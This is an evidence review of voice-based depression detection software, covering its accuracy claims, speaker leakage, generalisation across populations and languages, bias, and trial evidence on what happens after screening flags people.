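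In *Digital Voice Journaling for Depressive Symptoms in Youth*, Ku, Wong and colleagues (2026) followed 68 young adults with depressive symptoms for a week. Twice a day, a chatbot asked them about their mood, guilt, anxiety and physical symptoms. Interviewers rated their depression before and after the week. The best models predicted which participants would no longer have significant symptoms with an AUC of 0.88, but they also used each person's starting score. That score alone is quite predictive, since 34 of the 55 people who started with mild symptoms recovered, compared with two of the other 13. The models also predicted recovery, whereas a relapse monitor needs to detect worsening.

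Data on such changes are hard to collect. *Disentangling Depression from Cognitive Decline in Elderly Speech Using Concurrent Clinical Assessments* (2026) assessed 89 older Koreans with mild cognitive impairment yearly, and only 18 switched between depressed and not depressed.

A weekly text message with the two PHQ-2 questions would also be a cheap way to monitor for relapse. Some people would stop answering, as they stopped recording diaries, but a supplier should still show that its software detects relapses that the messages miss.

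### Comparing people with their own past

Some people always speak slowly or in a low monotone. Comparing Ruth's speech with her usual speech, as IHearYou does, should stop the software from flagging her normal voice as a symptom. This works only if her voice has a stable baseline and her departures from it follow her mood.

There is good evidence that a person's speech has a stable baseline. *Word-Aligned Prosody Reflects Speaker Differences More Than Depression or PTSD Severity* (Yeh, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) measured pitch, pitch range, loudness and word length in 99 podcast speakers. Each speaker's episodes were divided into two sets, and the averages of the two sets correlated at 0.73 to 0.90. For pitch and loudness, 10 to 20 words were enough to get a fairly consistent average. Some of this consistency may come from the microphone, though, so a new phone could be mistaken for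 a change in the person.

The evidence that departures from the baseline follow symptoms is much weaker. Yeh and colleagues studied people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks, who recorded daily video diaries and rated their symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) on the same days. Across 5,311 days of recordings, the correlations between changes in a person's voice and changes in their symptoms were all between −0.04 and 0.04, which is practically zero.

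These four simple measurements are close to the ones IHearYou compares with a person's baseline, although PTSD differs from depression and a trained model might find patterns the measurements miss. A supplier that relies on personal baselines should therefore be able to produce recordings of the same people when well and when depressed, and show that its scores changed.

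## Checking whether an accuracy claim holds

Suppliers usually quote a sensitivity and a specificity, or an AUC. These figures come from one test on a particular group of people, recorded in a particular way, and can be much lower for other people or recordings. A buyer who knows little about machine learning can still spot most of the problems by reading the study behind the figures.

### Who took the test

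Mazur and colleagues tested Kintsugi's earlier voice model, and three of the five authors worked for the company. The team recruited adults in the US and Canada through Reddit, Craigslist, Facebook and Instagram, and paid them $5 to fill in the PHQ-9 and talk for at least 25 seconds in answer to "How was your day?" At a PHQ-9 cutoff of 10, the model had a sensitivity of 71.3% and a specificity of 73.5%.

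Most of the people who enrolled don't appear in those figures. The team excluded 64,058 of the 85,530 for failing at least one entry requirement. Much of this was routine for a paid online survey, such as removing incomplete, duplicate or fraudulent entries. But the team also dropped 6,574 of the remaining 21,472 people, almost a third, because their audio was unusable. A clinic should find out how many of its own recordings the software would reject.

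That left 14,898 people, 10,442 for training the model and 4,456 for testing it. For 920 of the 4,456, the software recommended further evaluation instead of giving an answer, and the sensitivity and specificity exclude these people. The published percentages imply that about 1,610 of the other 3,536 had scored 10 or higher, and that the software flagged about 1,150 of them. If the same share of the 920 had scored that high, the software flagged about 57% of all the high scorers. Fewer than six in ten of the 4,456 got a correct answer. Withholding an answer in doubtful cases is sensible, but somebody then has to give those people a questionnaire.

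The volunteers were also far more likely to be depressed than the public. Just over 45% scored above the cutoff, while Mazur and colleagues put the share of Americans who have a major depressive episode at 8.6%. Because depression was so common among the volunteers, 69% of the software's flags were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, only about 23% would be correct in a clinic where 10% of patients are depressed.

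Sensitivity and specificity can also change with the group being tested. Muntean-Codrea and colleagues reviewed 37 evaluations, and the median AUC among those that reported one was 0.86. That looks better than Kintsugi's results, but research of this kind typically compares diagnosed patients with healthy volunteers. A waiting room also contains people who are grieving, in pain or mildly low, and they are harder to classify. Half of the evaluations had 118 participants or fewer, so some of the high scores may be due to chance.

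The reference standard in the Kintsugi study was the PHQ-9, which is itself sometimes wrong. Veeva's *Kintsugi Voice Device Pilot Study*, a trial-registry entry, describes a plan to compare the software with a psychiatrist's structured diagnostic interview, which is a better standard. But the plan was to run the software on audio from that same interview, in which the psychiatrist asks about symptoms, so good results would not show that it works on ordinary conversation.

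### Whether the training and test data share voices

Researchers often cut recordings into short pieces to get more training examples. If pieces of one person's interview end up in both the training and the test data, a model can learn that the voice belongs to a depressed person and repeat that label. This problem, called speaker leakage, makes software look accurate in a study and then fail on new patients.

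Much of the evidence on leakage comes from the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ), which the MIT team used. It contains 189 interviews in English, one per person, each lasting 5 to 20 minutes and conducted by an on-screen interviewer called Ellie. Of the people interviewed, 56 count as depressed. In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues re-examined 25 studies of depression detection from speech and found that 20 had used this small collection. They also point out that many of its participants are army veterans, who may have particularly poor mental health.

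Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, measured how much leakage matters. They cut the DAIC-WOZ interviews into 6,545 segments and set aside 714 for testing, which were half of the segments from 38 people. They then trained each model on two different training sets. The first contained the 5,117 segments from the other 151 people. For the second, they replaced 714 of those segments with the unused half from the 38 test people. Both training sets were the same size and the test set was identical, so only the overlap in voices could explain a difference in results.

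A fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 model classified 97.65% of the test segments correctly when its training data included the same people, and 58.74% when it did not. After training on those people, it could also identify which of the 38 was speaking 91% of the time. The researchers tried training the model to discard information about identity, but it could still identify the speaker 67% of the time, and its accuracy on depression was still 95%. Because each person gave only one interview, the model may have recognised the microphone, the room or the topic as well as the voice, and recognising any of these would not help it classify a new patient.

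It helps to compare 58.74% with the accuracy of always giving the same answer. Always guessing "not depressed" would be right for 133 of the 189 people in DAIC-WOZ, or 70%, but would never identify a depressed person. This isn't quite the right comparison, though, because Yeh and colleagues scored segments from 38 people, and the depressed people among them may have supplied a larger share of the segments. Two results in their table, both with 54.76% accuracy, exactly match what a model would get by giving every segment the same answer. If that is what happened, a constant guess would score about 55% on this test, and the fine-tuned model beat it by only four points. The best of the twelve versions reached 70% on new voices, which would then be a real but modest improvement.

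Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, found a similar effect with a simpler classifier. When they let segments from the same person into both sets, the classifier's AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.93 on Mandarin interviews and from 0.64 to 0.89 on E-DAIC, an extended version of DAIC-WOZ.

The audit by Sha and colleagues found leakage, or a high risk of it, in 12 of the 25 studies. The evidence is stronger for some than for others. In one study, the published code put the same speakers in both sets, while in two others the main evidence was that the error curves for training and validation data were suspiciously similar.

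Leakage probably doesn't explain all the high scores in this literature. Sha and colleagues list each study's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The twelve suspect studies average 0.57 and the other thirteen average 0.56. Some leaks may have escaped the audit, but luck could also play a part. Only one of the 25 studies repeated its analysis with different random starting points. When Sha and colleagues ran a simple classifier 50 times, changing only the random choices, its accuracy ranged from 50% to 76%. A supplier can therefore make a useless model look decent by reporting the best of many runs.

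### A study that found no signal

Sha and colleagues also tried to detect depression themselves, with no speaker in both the training and test data. They used Bridge2AI, a collection of recordings from 833 patients at five specialty clinics in North America, and counted a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more as depression. Their best model had a sensitivity of 49% and a specificity of 59%. These add up to 108%, compared with 100% for flagging people at random. Another model had an accuracy of 78% but found only 14% of the depressed people. The researchers concluded that they had no reliable evidence that audio reveals mental disorders.

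This null result has limits of its own. Only about 100 patients counted as depressed, which is enough to show that these models did much worse than Kintsugi's but very few to train a model on. The researchers also had only measurements that others had taken from the audio, not the audio itself, so they couldn't use a pretrained speech encoder. Three of their models used just eleven measurements per person, such as speaking rate and jitter, and the fourth was a small neural network trained from scratch.

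Patients all read the same short passage about rainbows. Sha and colleagues call the recordings naturalistic because the rooms and microphones varied, but reading aloud isn't conversation. They got much the same results when patients retold a story. Many patients had come to the clinics with neurological or voice disorders, which could hide the effects of depression on speech. The study is good evidence against using simple measurements of people reading aloud to detect depression, but much weaker evidence against using large models of spontaneous speech.

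Abramenko and colleagues, who built the open Kintsugi model, had far more data, with 5,353 people in their test set. An audio-only version reached an AUC of 0.77, and a transcript-only version reached 0.75. People had talked about topics such as holidays, so these results are hard to attribute to descriptions of their symptoms.

The paper states that no speaker appears in more than one of the training, validation and test groups, but the three groups add up to 35,143 people, 686 more than the total it gives. This may be a counting error. If all 686 were in both the training and test groups, they would make up 13% of the test group, enough to raise the score somewhat but not to account for it. A buyer who finds such a mismatch should ask about it. A test on recordings from a different project would be better still, because overlap is then very unlikely.

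### Whether the result carries over to other people

In November 2026, Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues published such a test in *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*. They ran the open Kintsugi model, without adjusting it, on DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, and it reached an AUC of 0.71 on both. The second result adds little because E-DAIC is an extension of DAIC-WOZ, but together the results suggest that the model detects something in the speech of people it wasn't trained on.

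The researchers then tried it on 136 women about 22 weeks pregnant, recruited through an online survey panel. Each woman had recorded herself talking and reading aloud and filled in two questionnaires. The AUC was 0.510, practically chance, against the PHQ-8 and 0.645 against a modified version of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale. The women and the recordings were the same in both comparisons, so only the questionnaire could account for the difference.

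The poor result may be partly due to the PHQ-8, which includes questions about sleep, appetite and energy. Pregnancy itself affects all three, so a pregnant woman can get a high score without being depressed. The Edinburgh scale focuses more on feelings, and the model's score was most closely related to that scale's item on crying, though the correlation was only 0.26.

The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The comparison was unplanned, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two AUCs runs from 0.02 to 0.25. The interval for the PHQ-8 result runs from 0.41 to 0.61, so the model could have a weak ability to rank pregnant women that this test was too small to detect. The survey site had also replaced the Edinburgh scale's usual answer options with a generic set, from "Yes, all of the time" to "No, not at all". Even the better AUC, 0.645, would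 be poor for a screening test.

Wiley and colleagues also trained a model on their pregnant participants, but it performed at chance both on those participants and on the two interview collections. Another classifier, using the same kind of voice measurements, identified which project a recording came from with an AUC of almost 0.9. Differences in microphones or instructions can evidently be much easier to detect in the audio than depression is.

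The Kintsugi model's scores looked much the same whether it ranked people well or hardly at all, so an operator couldn't detect the failure from the scores alone. To detect it, someone has to collect questionnaires or interviews from the new group and compare them with the model's output. In Muntean-Codrea and colleagues' review, only 12 of the 37 evaluations had tested a model on a separately collected set of recordings.

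Results sometimes carry over to a new group, so a buyer can't assume that software will fail there. *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis* (2025) reports only a modest drop in performance when models that used acoustic features were applied to people with multiple sclerosis, a disease that can affect speech.

### Whether it works on real conversations

The study of health-plan calls by Karlin and colleagues comes closest to passive monitoring in practice. The researchers were from Highmark Health, the organisation behind the plan, and Ellipsis Health, which made the software. Ellipsis refined the software on 1,336 calls for which it had the members' PHQ-8 scores. It then had to submit predictions for another 671 calls, from different members, before receiving their scores. This is a strong design because the company couldn't adjust the software to fit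 those scores.

On those 671 calls, the AUC was 0.81 at the usual cutoff of 10, and between 0.79 and 0.85 at other cutoffs. When the threshold was set to make sensitivity and specificity equal, both were 72%. The predicted scores were off by about four points on average, on a scale from 0 to 24.

It is hard to tell how much of this result came from members talking about their depression, since most of the calls were with mental health case managers. Even with the questionnaire cut out, a member might have described a bad week before it or talked about the answers afterwards. Annotators looked for the questions to remove in the case manager's half of an automatic transcript, and Karlin and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in separating the speakers affected the removal, so the software may still have received part of the questionnaire in some calls.

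Calls with other case managers, such as those who deal with surgery, are a better guide to ordinary conversation. On the 110 such calls in the final test, the software's predictions followed the members' scores less closely than on the mental health calls, and the average error was 4.4 points instead of 4.0. There was no such gap on the 249 calls of this kind used to refine the software. But case managers in these departments don't routinely give the PHQ-9, and every call in the study included one, so some may have given it because the member already seemed depressed.

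The case manager's words may also have helped the system, since its language-scoring part read both sides of the call. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) trained models on only the interviewer's words or only the participant's, using DAIC-WOZ, E-DAIC and an Italian collection. The models trained on the interviewer's words often did as well as the others or better. In the English interviews, they relied on the question "Do you still go to therapy?", which Ellie would be unlikely to ask someone who had never been. *DAIC-WOZ* (2024), an earlier paper named after the collection, found that the most revealing prompts came late in the interview, when Ellie asks more personal questions about mental health.

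This seems to conflict with Lin's finding that the interviewer's side of such interviews contains little information. But Lin used ready-made language models to assess the text, while Watawana and colleagues trained theirs on labelled interviews, from which a model can learn that a particular follow-up question tends to go with depression. The health-plan software was also trained on labelled conversations. Still, the effect isn't consistent. On the DAIC-WOZ test interviews, Longformer, the type of model used for the health-plan calls, did better with the participant's words.

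Separate results for sound and for words would help to settle the matter, but Karlin and colleagues report only the combined score. Ellipsis published separate figures for an earlier system in *Robust Speech and Natural Language Processing Models for Depression Screening* (Lu, Harati and colleagues, 2024). The test used people who had answered an app's prompts about topics such as relationships and home life, none of whom had contributed to the training data. The AUC was 0.78 for sound and 0.83 for words. Sound alone can therefore work fairly well on prompted speech, but its accuracy on the calls is unknown. A buyer should ask for the missing figures, and for a test on calls in which nobody mentions mood, treatment or symptoms.

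Karlin and colleagues also looked at 42 calls for which the software's result was very different from that of the PHQ-8 questionnaire. Therapists who listened to the calls without the questionnaire agreed with the software about twice as often as with the PHQ-8. This might mean that the software had detected depression that members didn't report. But the therapists and the software judged the same conversations, so both would make the same mistake if a member sounded cheerful while feeling dreadful. A diagnostic interview would be a better way to decide whether the software or the questionnaire was right.

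### How these results fit together

The larger studies and the tests on new groups give a fairly consistent picture once the differences between them are taken into account.

| Test | Speech | People tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abramenko and colleagues, audio only | Short recordings about everyday topics | 5,353 | 0.77 |
| Lu and colleagues, sound | Answers about personal life | About 3,000 | 0.78 |
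| Lu and colleagues, words | The same answers | About 3,000 | 0.83 |
| Karlin and colleagues, sound and words | Health-plan calls, mostly about mental health | 671 | 0.81 |
| Wiley and colleagues, open Kintsugi model | DAIC-WOZ interviews | 189 | 0.71 |
| The same model, against the PHQ-8 | Recordings made in pregnancy | 136 | 0.51 |
| The same model, against the modified Edinburgh scale | The same recordings | 136 | 0.65 |

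Software would get an AUC of 0.75 if depressed people's scores were, on average, about one standard deviation higher than everyone else's. Many depressed people would still sound and talk like people who are well, and many people who are well would sound depressed. A large model can learn this difference from tens of thousands of speakers, but a small model trained on a hundred depressed patients may not find it, especially if everyone reads the same passage.

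A real signal is therefore consistent with Sha and colleagues' null result. The 98% in Yeh and colleagues' study is still not a believable measure of detecting depression, because most of that score vanished when the voices were new. The signal is also weak enough that a different questionnaire, microphone or group of people could hide it, as may have happened in pregnancy.

The health-plan result is higher than most of the others, but the task was easier. The software used words as well as sound, it had the case manager's side of the conversation, and most of the calls were about mental health. The AUC for calls about bills would probably be nearer 0.7 than 0.8, but that is a guess because none of these studies tested such calls.

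### Sex, race, language and accent

Software that does well on average can still do badly for a particular group. In the Kintsugi study, sensitivity was 74.0% in women but 59.3% in men, so the software missed about four in ten of the men who had high PHQ-9 scores. Specificity was higher in men, at 83.9% compared with 68.9% in women. Sensitivity and specificity add up to about 143% for each sex, which suggests that the software distinguished depressed people from others about equally well in men and women, but tended to give men lower scores. A lower threshold for men would detect more of those who are depressed, but would also raise more false alarms. Reporting an AUC for each sex would not reveal this problem, because AUC doesn't depend on a threshold.

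Mazur and colleagues suggest that the model may have been trained on too few men, who made up only 27% of the training group. It may also have learned to treat a deeper voice as a sign of good health, because depression is less common in men. People aged 60 and over showed the same pattern as men, with a sensitivity of 63.4% and a specificity of 86.8%.

Other software has the opposite bias. *A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026) describes a model that correctly classified 82% of people in its E-DAIC test but worked better for young and middle-aged men than for others. Developers can sometimes reduce such gaps. In *Domain Adversarial Training for Mitigating Gender Bias in Speech-based Mental Health Detection* (2025), a method that took the speaker's gender into account raised the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, by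 up to 13 percentage points. But a correction that works on a few hundred research interviews still needs testing on the people a clinic serves.

The health-plan study reports an AUC of exactly 0.81 for all eleven subgroups in its final test, which were defined by age, sex, type of call and social vulnerability. Separate calculations would almost certainly not all match, particularly when one group had 51 people and another 462, so the tables may repeat the overall figure rather than show that the software is equally accurate for every group. In the same tables, the agreement between predicted and actual scores, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.61 among the least socially vulnerable members to 0.44 among the most vulnerable. The lower figure is uncertain because it comes from the group of 51, but it is a reason to check how well the software works for poorer patients.

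Karlin and colleagues had no data on race or ethnicity, and the studies that included it had conflicting results. Kintsugi's software had its highest sensitivity, 80.3%, among Hispanic speakers. In Lu and colleagues' study, the sound model did worst on Hispanic speakers, with an AUC of 0.68 compared with 0.78 overall, while the word model did nearly as well on them as it did overall. Both results come from fairly small groups, and some variation is expected when researchers compare many groups. Still, good results for one product don't show that another product is accurate.

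Using a classifier in a new language is riskier. Pattanayak and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on English interviews and tested them on ten Mandarin speakers, five of them depressed. The classifiers labelled all ten as not depressed, so they had perfect specificity but missed every depressed person. When the training data also included Mandarin, they found three of the five. A larger speech encoder improved the results in English but worsened them in Mandarin. The test was tiny, and the English and Mandarin recordings differed in more than language.

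Some signs of depression may be common to several languages. Tao and colleagues cite research that linked slower speech to more severe depression in English, Spanish and Dutch. They also cite models trained on German and Hungarian that worked on Italian. But 23 of the 37 evaluations in Muntean-Codrea and colleagues' review used Chinese-language recordings, so the review's typical results are a poor guide to the accuracy of an English-language product.

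There is even less evidence on accent. Mazur and colleagues say their sample covers a wide range of accents but don't report results for any of them. Lu and colleagues warn that accented and non-native speech can cause transcription errors, which would affect the language score. Their sound model reached an AUC of 0.84 in Florida and 0.74 in California, but people in different states differ in much more than accent.

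A clinic whose patients include many non-native speakers would therefore have to run its own test of the software. Estimating sensitivity in one group to within about ten percentage points takes roughly 80 depressed people from that group. If 10% of its patients are depressed, the clinic would need questionnaires or interviews from about 800 people in each group it wants to check.

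## What happens after someone is flagged

Suppose Tom has been depressed for a month but thinks he is just tired. A correct flag helps him only if someone sees it, reaches him, confirms that he is depressed and offers a treatment that he accepts and that works. Nearly all the evidence on these steps comes from studies of screening by questionnaire. There appears to be no published trial of what happens to people after software flags their speech, so anyone judging such software has to extrapolate from the questionnaire studies.

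### Four possible paths

Suppose software correctly flags 100 depressed people who are getting no treatment. Staff reach 70 of them, 50 come in for an assessment, and 30 start taking fluoxetine, a common antidepressant. In the pooled trials that the USPSTF reviewed, fluoxetine multiplied the odds of remission by 1.46, typically over about eight weeks. If 30% of these patients would have recovered on a placebo, about 38% recover on the drug, so the 100 correct flags lead to two or three extra recoveries. The drop-out figures are invented, and psychotherapy or a sympathetic doctor may help some of the others, but far fewer people will benefit than are correctly flagged.

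In Taiwan, free health checkups for people aged 40 and over include two questions about low mood and loss of interest. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of health checkup with depression screening on depression treatment and outcomes*, followed almost five million people who had these checkups. Only 10.8% of those who screened positive started treatment for depression during the study. Some of the others presumably didn't have depression and needed no treatment, but the researchers still consider the rate low and note that doctors had no standard procedure for following up a positive result.

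Suppose Ruth isn't depressed, and the software flagged her only because of what her husband said about his shelf. If a nurse phones, asks a few questions and drops the matter, Ruth loses ten minutes and may be irritated. But a hurried doctor might instead hear that she has been sleeping badly and prescribe an antidepressant. A draft of the Canadian screening guideline described a false positive as someone whom a psychiatric evaluation finds not to be depressed, but an outside reviewer told the Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care (2025) that most Canadian patients would never be sent for one. The assessment meant to catch false alarms may therefore not happen.

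If the software misses Tom's depression, he is no worse off than he would be without the software, as long as nobody treats the lack of a flag as a sign that he is well. A correct all-clear is of little use unless it saves someone work. A clinic could save work by giving questionnaires only to patients the software flags, but then a depressed patient it missed might never be given the PHQ-9, even if he would have scored 15 on it.

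### Why the US and Canada disagree about screening

The USPSTF bases its recommendation to screen all adults on 17 randomised trials with 18,437 participants. People offered a screening programme were less likely to be depressed about six months later, with an odds ratio of 0.60. If 20% of the comparison group were depressed at that point, about 13% of the screened group would be. People with high symptom scores at the start were also more likely to recover if they were in a screening group. However, average symptom scores improved by only about one point more in the screening groups than in the comparison groups, a difference that could be due to chance.

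The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care, in *Depression in Adults (Update)* (2025), strongly recommends against screening adults with a questionnaire and a cutoff. The recommendation excludes people who have a history of depression or whose doctor suspects it, and the task force still wants clinicians to ask patients how they are. It relied on three trials with 3,804 people: new mothers in Hong Kong, people with osteoarthritis, and people who had recently had a heart attack or similar emergency. One trial gave moderately certain evidence that screening makes little or no difference, and the task force considers the other two trials' results very uncertain.

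Stevermer and Cronk (2026) argued for screening, and Agarwal and Lang (2026) argued against it, in *Is Questionnaire-Based Screening for Depression Worthwhile in Primary Care?*, a pair of editorials in American Family Physician. Neither side was neutral, since Stevermer belonged to the US task force at the time and Lang is the first author of the full Canadian guideline.

The US task force reviewed 17 trials and the Canadian task force reviewed three, but only the Hong Kong trial was in both reviews. The US task force left out the other two Canadian-reviewed trials because everyone in them had a particular illness. In 13 of the 17 trials in the US review, researchers screened everybody but gave the results only to clinicians treating the intervention group. Stevermer and Cronk acknowledge that this slightly changes the question from whether screening helps to whether giving clinicians the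 results helps.

For passive monitoring, the second question is more useful. Filling in a questionnaire might prompt someone to mention their mood to a doctor, so a comparison group that has filled one in may not get quite the same care as people who were never screened. With software that runs in the background, people answer no questions, and those whose results stay hidden get much the same care as they would without it.

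Agarwal and Lang's stronger objection is that much of the favourable evidence comes from programmes that also gave patients extra care, such as counselling, help with referrals or regular follow-up, which may be why the patients recovered. The participants were also unusual, since 93% were women and seven of the 17 trials took place during pregnancy or soon after birth. The US evidence is therefore a weak guide to screening middle-aged men when they phone about a bill.

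The Canadian evidence is no better suited to passive monitoring. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care strongly recommends against screening, which seems odd when so little is known. It explains that it advises against a service when the service is certain to place significant demands on resources and nobody has shown a benefit. It also worries that false alarms would use up mental health care that is already hard to get in Canada.

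The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care has become more opposed to depression screening over time. Stevermer and Cronk write that it has never recommended screening, but according to *Potential harm, but no demonstrated benefit from depression screening in primary care* (Thombs, 2011), it recommended screening at the time wherever practices could coordinate assessment and treatment. Its next guideline, in 2013, weakly recommended against routine screening.

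Supporters of screening also insist on follow-up. The American College of Preventive Medicine (2026) wants every primary care practice to have systems for accurate diagnosis, referral and treatment. Even the US evidence therefore gives little support to a proposal that only buys monitoring software. A proposal that also funds care managers and treatment places is closer to what the successful trials tested, although much of its benefit might come from the care managers.

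### What happened when people got an automatic message

The cheapest way to act on a flag is to send the person a message. The German DISCOVER trial tested this with the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, which 4,878 people completed. Researchers had advertised the study as being about "stress and psychological well-being", so participants hadn't come looking for a depression test. They then randomised 1,178 participants to one of three groups. All 1,178 had scored 10 or more and had not been diagnosed with or treated for depression in the past year.

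One group got no feedback. A second got a standard message saying that they had significant depressive symptoms and should see a professional, with information about treatment and links to services. The third got a message tailored to each person, which might mention that they had reported low spirits and poor sleep, or that depression is common in pregnancy.

Six months later, average PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 3.4 points without feedback, 3.5 with standard feedback and 3.7 with tailored feedback. These differences could easily have arisen by chance. The groups were also equally likely to seek help or to start psychotherapy or antidepressants.

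All three groups improved because people who enter a study when they feel bad often feel better later anyway. A company that messaged everyone it flagged and reassessed them six months later could see the same improvement even if the messages helped nobody. It would need a comparison group to know whether they had helped.

The messages failed even though 95% of those offered feedback opened it, according to Sikorski and colleagues. Only a third clicked on anything in it. In their analysis, 87% of participants had already thought that they were, or might be, depressed, so most of them learned little from the message. Tom doesn't suspect that he is depressed, so a message might surprise him into seeing a doctor. He might also think it was a mistake, particularly if it came from software that had listened to him discussing a bill.

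### Whether feedback made suicidal thoughts worse

In 2025, Sikorski and colleagues reanalyzed the DISCOVER data to look for harm. Most of the results were reassuring, but after a month, suicidal thoughts had become worse in 37 of 300 people who got standard feedback (12.3%), compared with 20 of 312 who got none (6.4%). Among people who got tailored feedback, they had become worse in 24 of 297 (8.1%), which isn't clearly different from no feedback.

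"Worse" here means a rise of at least one point on the last PHQ-9 item, for example from "not at all" to "several days". The researchers did not measure suicidal behaviour.

The finding could easily be a fluke. The researchers compared the feedback groups with the no-feedback group 16 times, over five kinds of harm, without correcting for the number of comparisons. Even if feedback had no effect, 16 independent tests would produce at least one "significant" difference more than half the time. The P value of 0.01 would not be significant after the usual correction. By six months the gap had almost gone, at 10.5% against 9.4%. It is also hard to see why standard feedback would be harmful and tailored feedback would not, since people used the two in much the same way.

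The gap also narrowed and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had got worse. But assigning dropouts in every group the same bad outcome makes any two groups look more alike, so this is weaker evidence against the finding than it seems.

There are still reasons to take the result seriously. Sikorski and colleagues suggest that getting a diagnosis from a web page might make people feel hopeless, and they cite an earlier study in which online screening with referrals to in-person care was followed by more internet searches about suicide. But Löwe, Scherer and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical effectiveness of patient-targeted feedback following depression screening in general practice*, recorded no increase in suicidality when patients got their results just before seeing their doctor. Seeing a doctor soon afterwards might make such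 a message safer.

This is weak evidence of a serious harm, and a fairly simple precaution is to send automatic messages about depression only when a trained person is available to talk. The precaution matters more for speech software than for questionnaires. Most of this software produces one overall score, with no list of symptoms to put in a tailored message, so its messages would resemble the standard feedback.

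### What missed cases cost

Missing a depressed person does harm if flagging them would have got them help sooner. Many would not have got help sooner even if flagged. The USPSTF cites estimates that only half of patients with major depression are identified, and that 35% of US adults with a depressive disorder receive care within a year of its onset. When software misses someone who would have got help, their depression continues to interfere with daily life. Untreated depression is also associated with heart problems and a higher risk of death.

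A missed case can also leave someone worse off than if they hadn't been screened. If Tom's app reports "no signs of depression", he may stop wondering whether he is more than just tired. In the Taiwanese study, people who screened negative don't seem to have been put off treatment, since 4.0% of them later started it, compared with 1.9% of people who had no checkup. But they also went to the doctor more often, the researchers followed them for longer, and some may have screened positive at a later checkup.

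The same figures are a reason not to give screening too much credit. Chen and colleagues found that after a checkup, new treatment for depression was about 1.6 times as common and psychiatric hospital admissions were 7% less common, but suicide was no less common overall. Only 13,559 of the roughly 207,000 newly treated people in the checkup group had screened positive. Even if the two questions led to treatment for all of them, this would explain only about an eighth of the difference in numbers between the groups. Most of the difference must have had other causes, such as talking to a doctor at the checkup or the kind of people who attend one.

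With passive monitoring, the clinician is more likely than the patient to be falsely reassured. A patient may not know that the software is running, but a clinician who gets alerts about some patients will naturally assume that the others are fine. Clinicians might then ask fewer questions about mood, which would be a loss because those questions can detect depression in people whose voices show no sign of it.

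None of these trials measured whether clinicians stop asking about mood, but a clinic can check by counting how often its doctors record asking about it before and after adopting the software. The clinic can also label unflagged patients "not assessed" instead of "negative".

### What false alarms cost

Agarwal and Lang argue that false positives lead to extra visits, referrals and prescriptions. The Canadian Task Force on Preventive Health Care makes a similar argument but says none of its three trials reported on these harms. DISCOVER offers some direct evidence of false positives. Interviewers reached 820 participants by phone and found that 306 (37%) did not have major depression despite their high scores.

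Within six months, about 35 of those 306 people (roughly one in nine) said that a professional had diagnosed them with depression or burnout, and 64 (roughly one in five) had started psychotherapy or medication. Some of this care was probably appropriate, since people can have burnout or need treatment for anxiety without major depression, and someone who was well at the interview may have become depressed later. These diagnoses and treatments were no more common among people who got feedback than among those who didn't.

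Sikorski and colleagues say that this refutes the most prominent criticism of online screening, but it does so only for messages like theirs. Their feedback led to neither unneeded nor needed treatment. A programme that got flagged people into care would probably increase both, because people flagged by mistake would come in too.

Unneeded treatment can do harm. The USPSTF judges the harms of antidepressants to be at most moderate and those of psychotherapy at most small. The US Food and Drug Administration's boxed warning on the most widely used antidepressants concerns suicidal thoughts in young people, and the USPSTF warns that poor follow-up can expose patients to the dangers it describes.

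Worry is harder to measure. At most 3% of any DISCOVER group became markedly more concerned or upset about their symptoms, and feedback made no difference. In phone interviews after six months, only nine of 909 people mentioned any bad effect of taking part. In interviews for other studies, though, some people said an online test result had shocked or discouraged them. Sikorski and colleagues suggest that their scale may have captured what people thought about their symptoms more than how they felt. They didn't measure stigma, so the trial can't show whether being wrongly labelled "depressed" does lasting damage.

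False alarms also take up appointments. If each flag takes 20 minutes to check, 30 flags a week will take ten hours of staff time. Agarwal and Lang point out that primary care doctors already have too little time for all the care that guidelines recommend. Staff who spend an hour establishing that Ruth is fine can't spend it with a patient whose depression is already known and badly treated.

### Who should receive the flag

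A flag can go to the speaker, a clinician, a relative or an emergency service. Researchers in Germany have run trials of telling patients or clinicians the results of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. In the GET.FEEDBACK.GP trial, by Löwe and colleagues, 8,129 patients in 64 general practices filled it in in the waiting room. For those who scored 10 or more and had no current diagnosis, the researchers chose at random whether to give the result before the appointment to nobody, only the doctor, or both the doctor and the patient.

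| Trial | Who received the result | Average fall in PHQ-9 score after six months |
|---|---|---|
| DISCOVER, online | Nobody | 3.4 |
| | The person, in a standard message | 3.5 |
| | The person, in a tailored message | 3.7 |
| GET.FEEDBACK.GP, general practice | Nobody | 4.2 |
| | The doctor | 4.2 |
| | The doctor and the patient | 4.9 |

Telling only the doctor had no measurable effect. Telling both the doctor and the patient may have helped a little. The difference was three quarters of a point on a 27-point scale, which is small and could be due to chance, although a statement from the researchers' hospital presents it as an established benefit.

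The doctors seem to have acted on the screening results. In *Cost-effectiveness of targeted feedback interventions after depression screening in primary care*, Kreis, König and colleagues (2026) found that patients whose doctor alone got the result used slightly more psychotherapy, fewer than two extra sessions on average, but their quality of life over the year was no better. The researchers conclude that neither kind of feedback was cost-effective for these patients as a whole, although treatment may take longer than a year to show benefits that justify its cost.

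Feedback to both looked much more worthwhile among patients whose depression an interview confirmed a month later. That analysis was exploratory, and nobody can identify those patients on the day they are flagged. Still, it suggests confirming depression before spending money.

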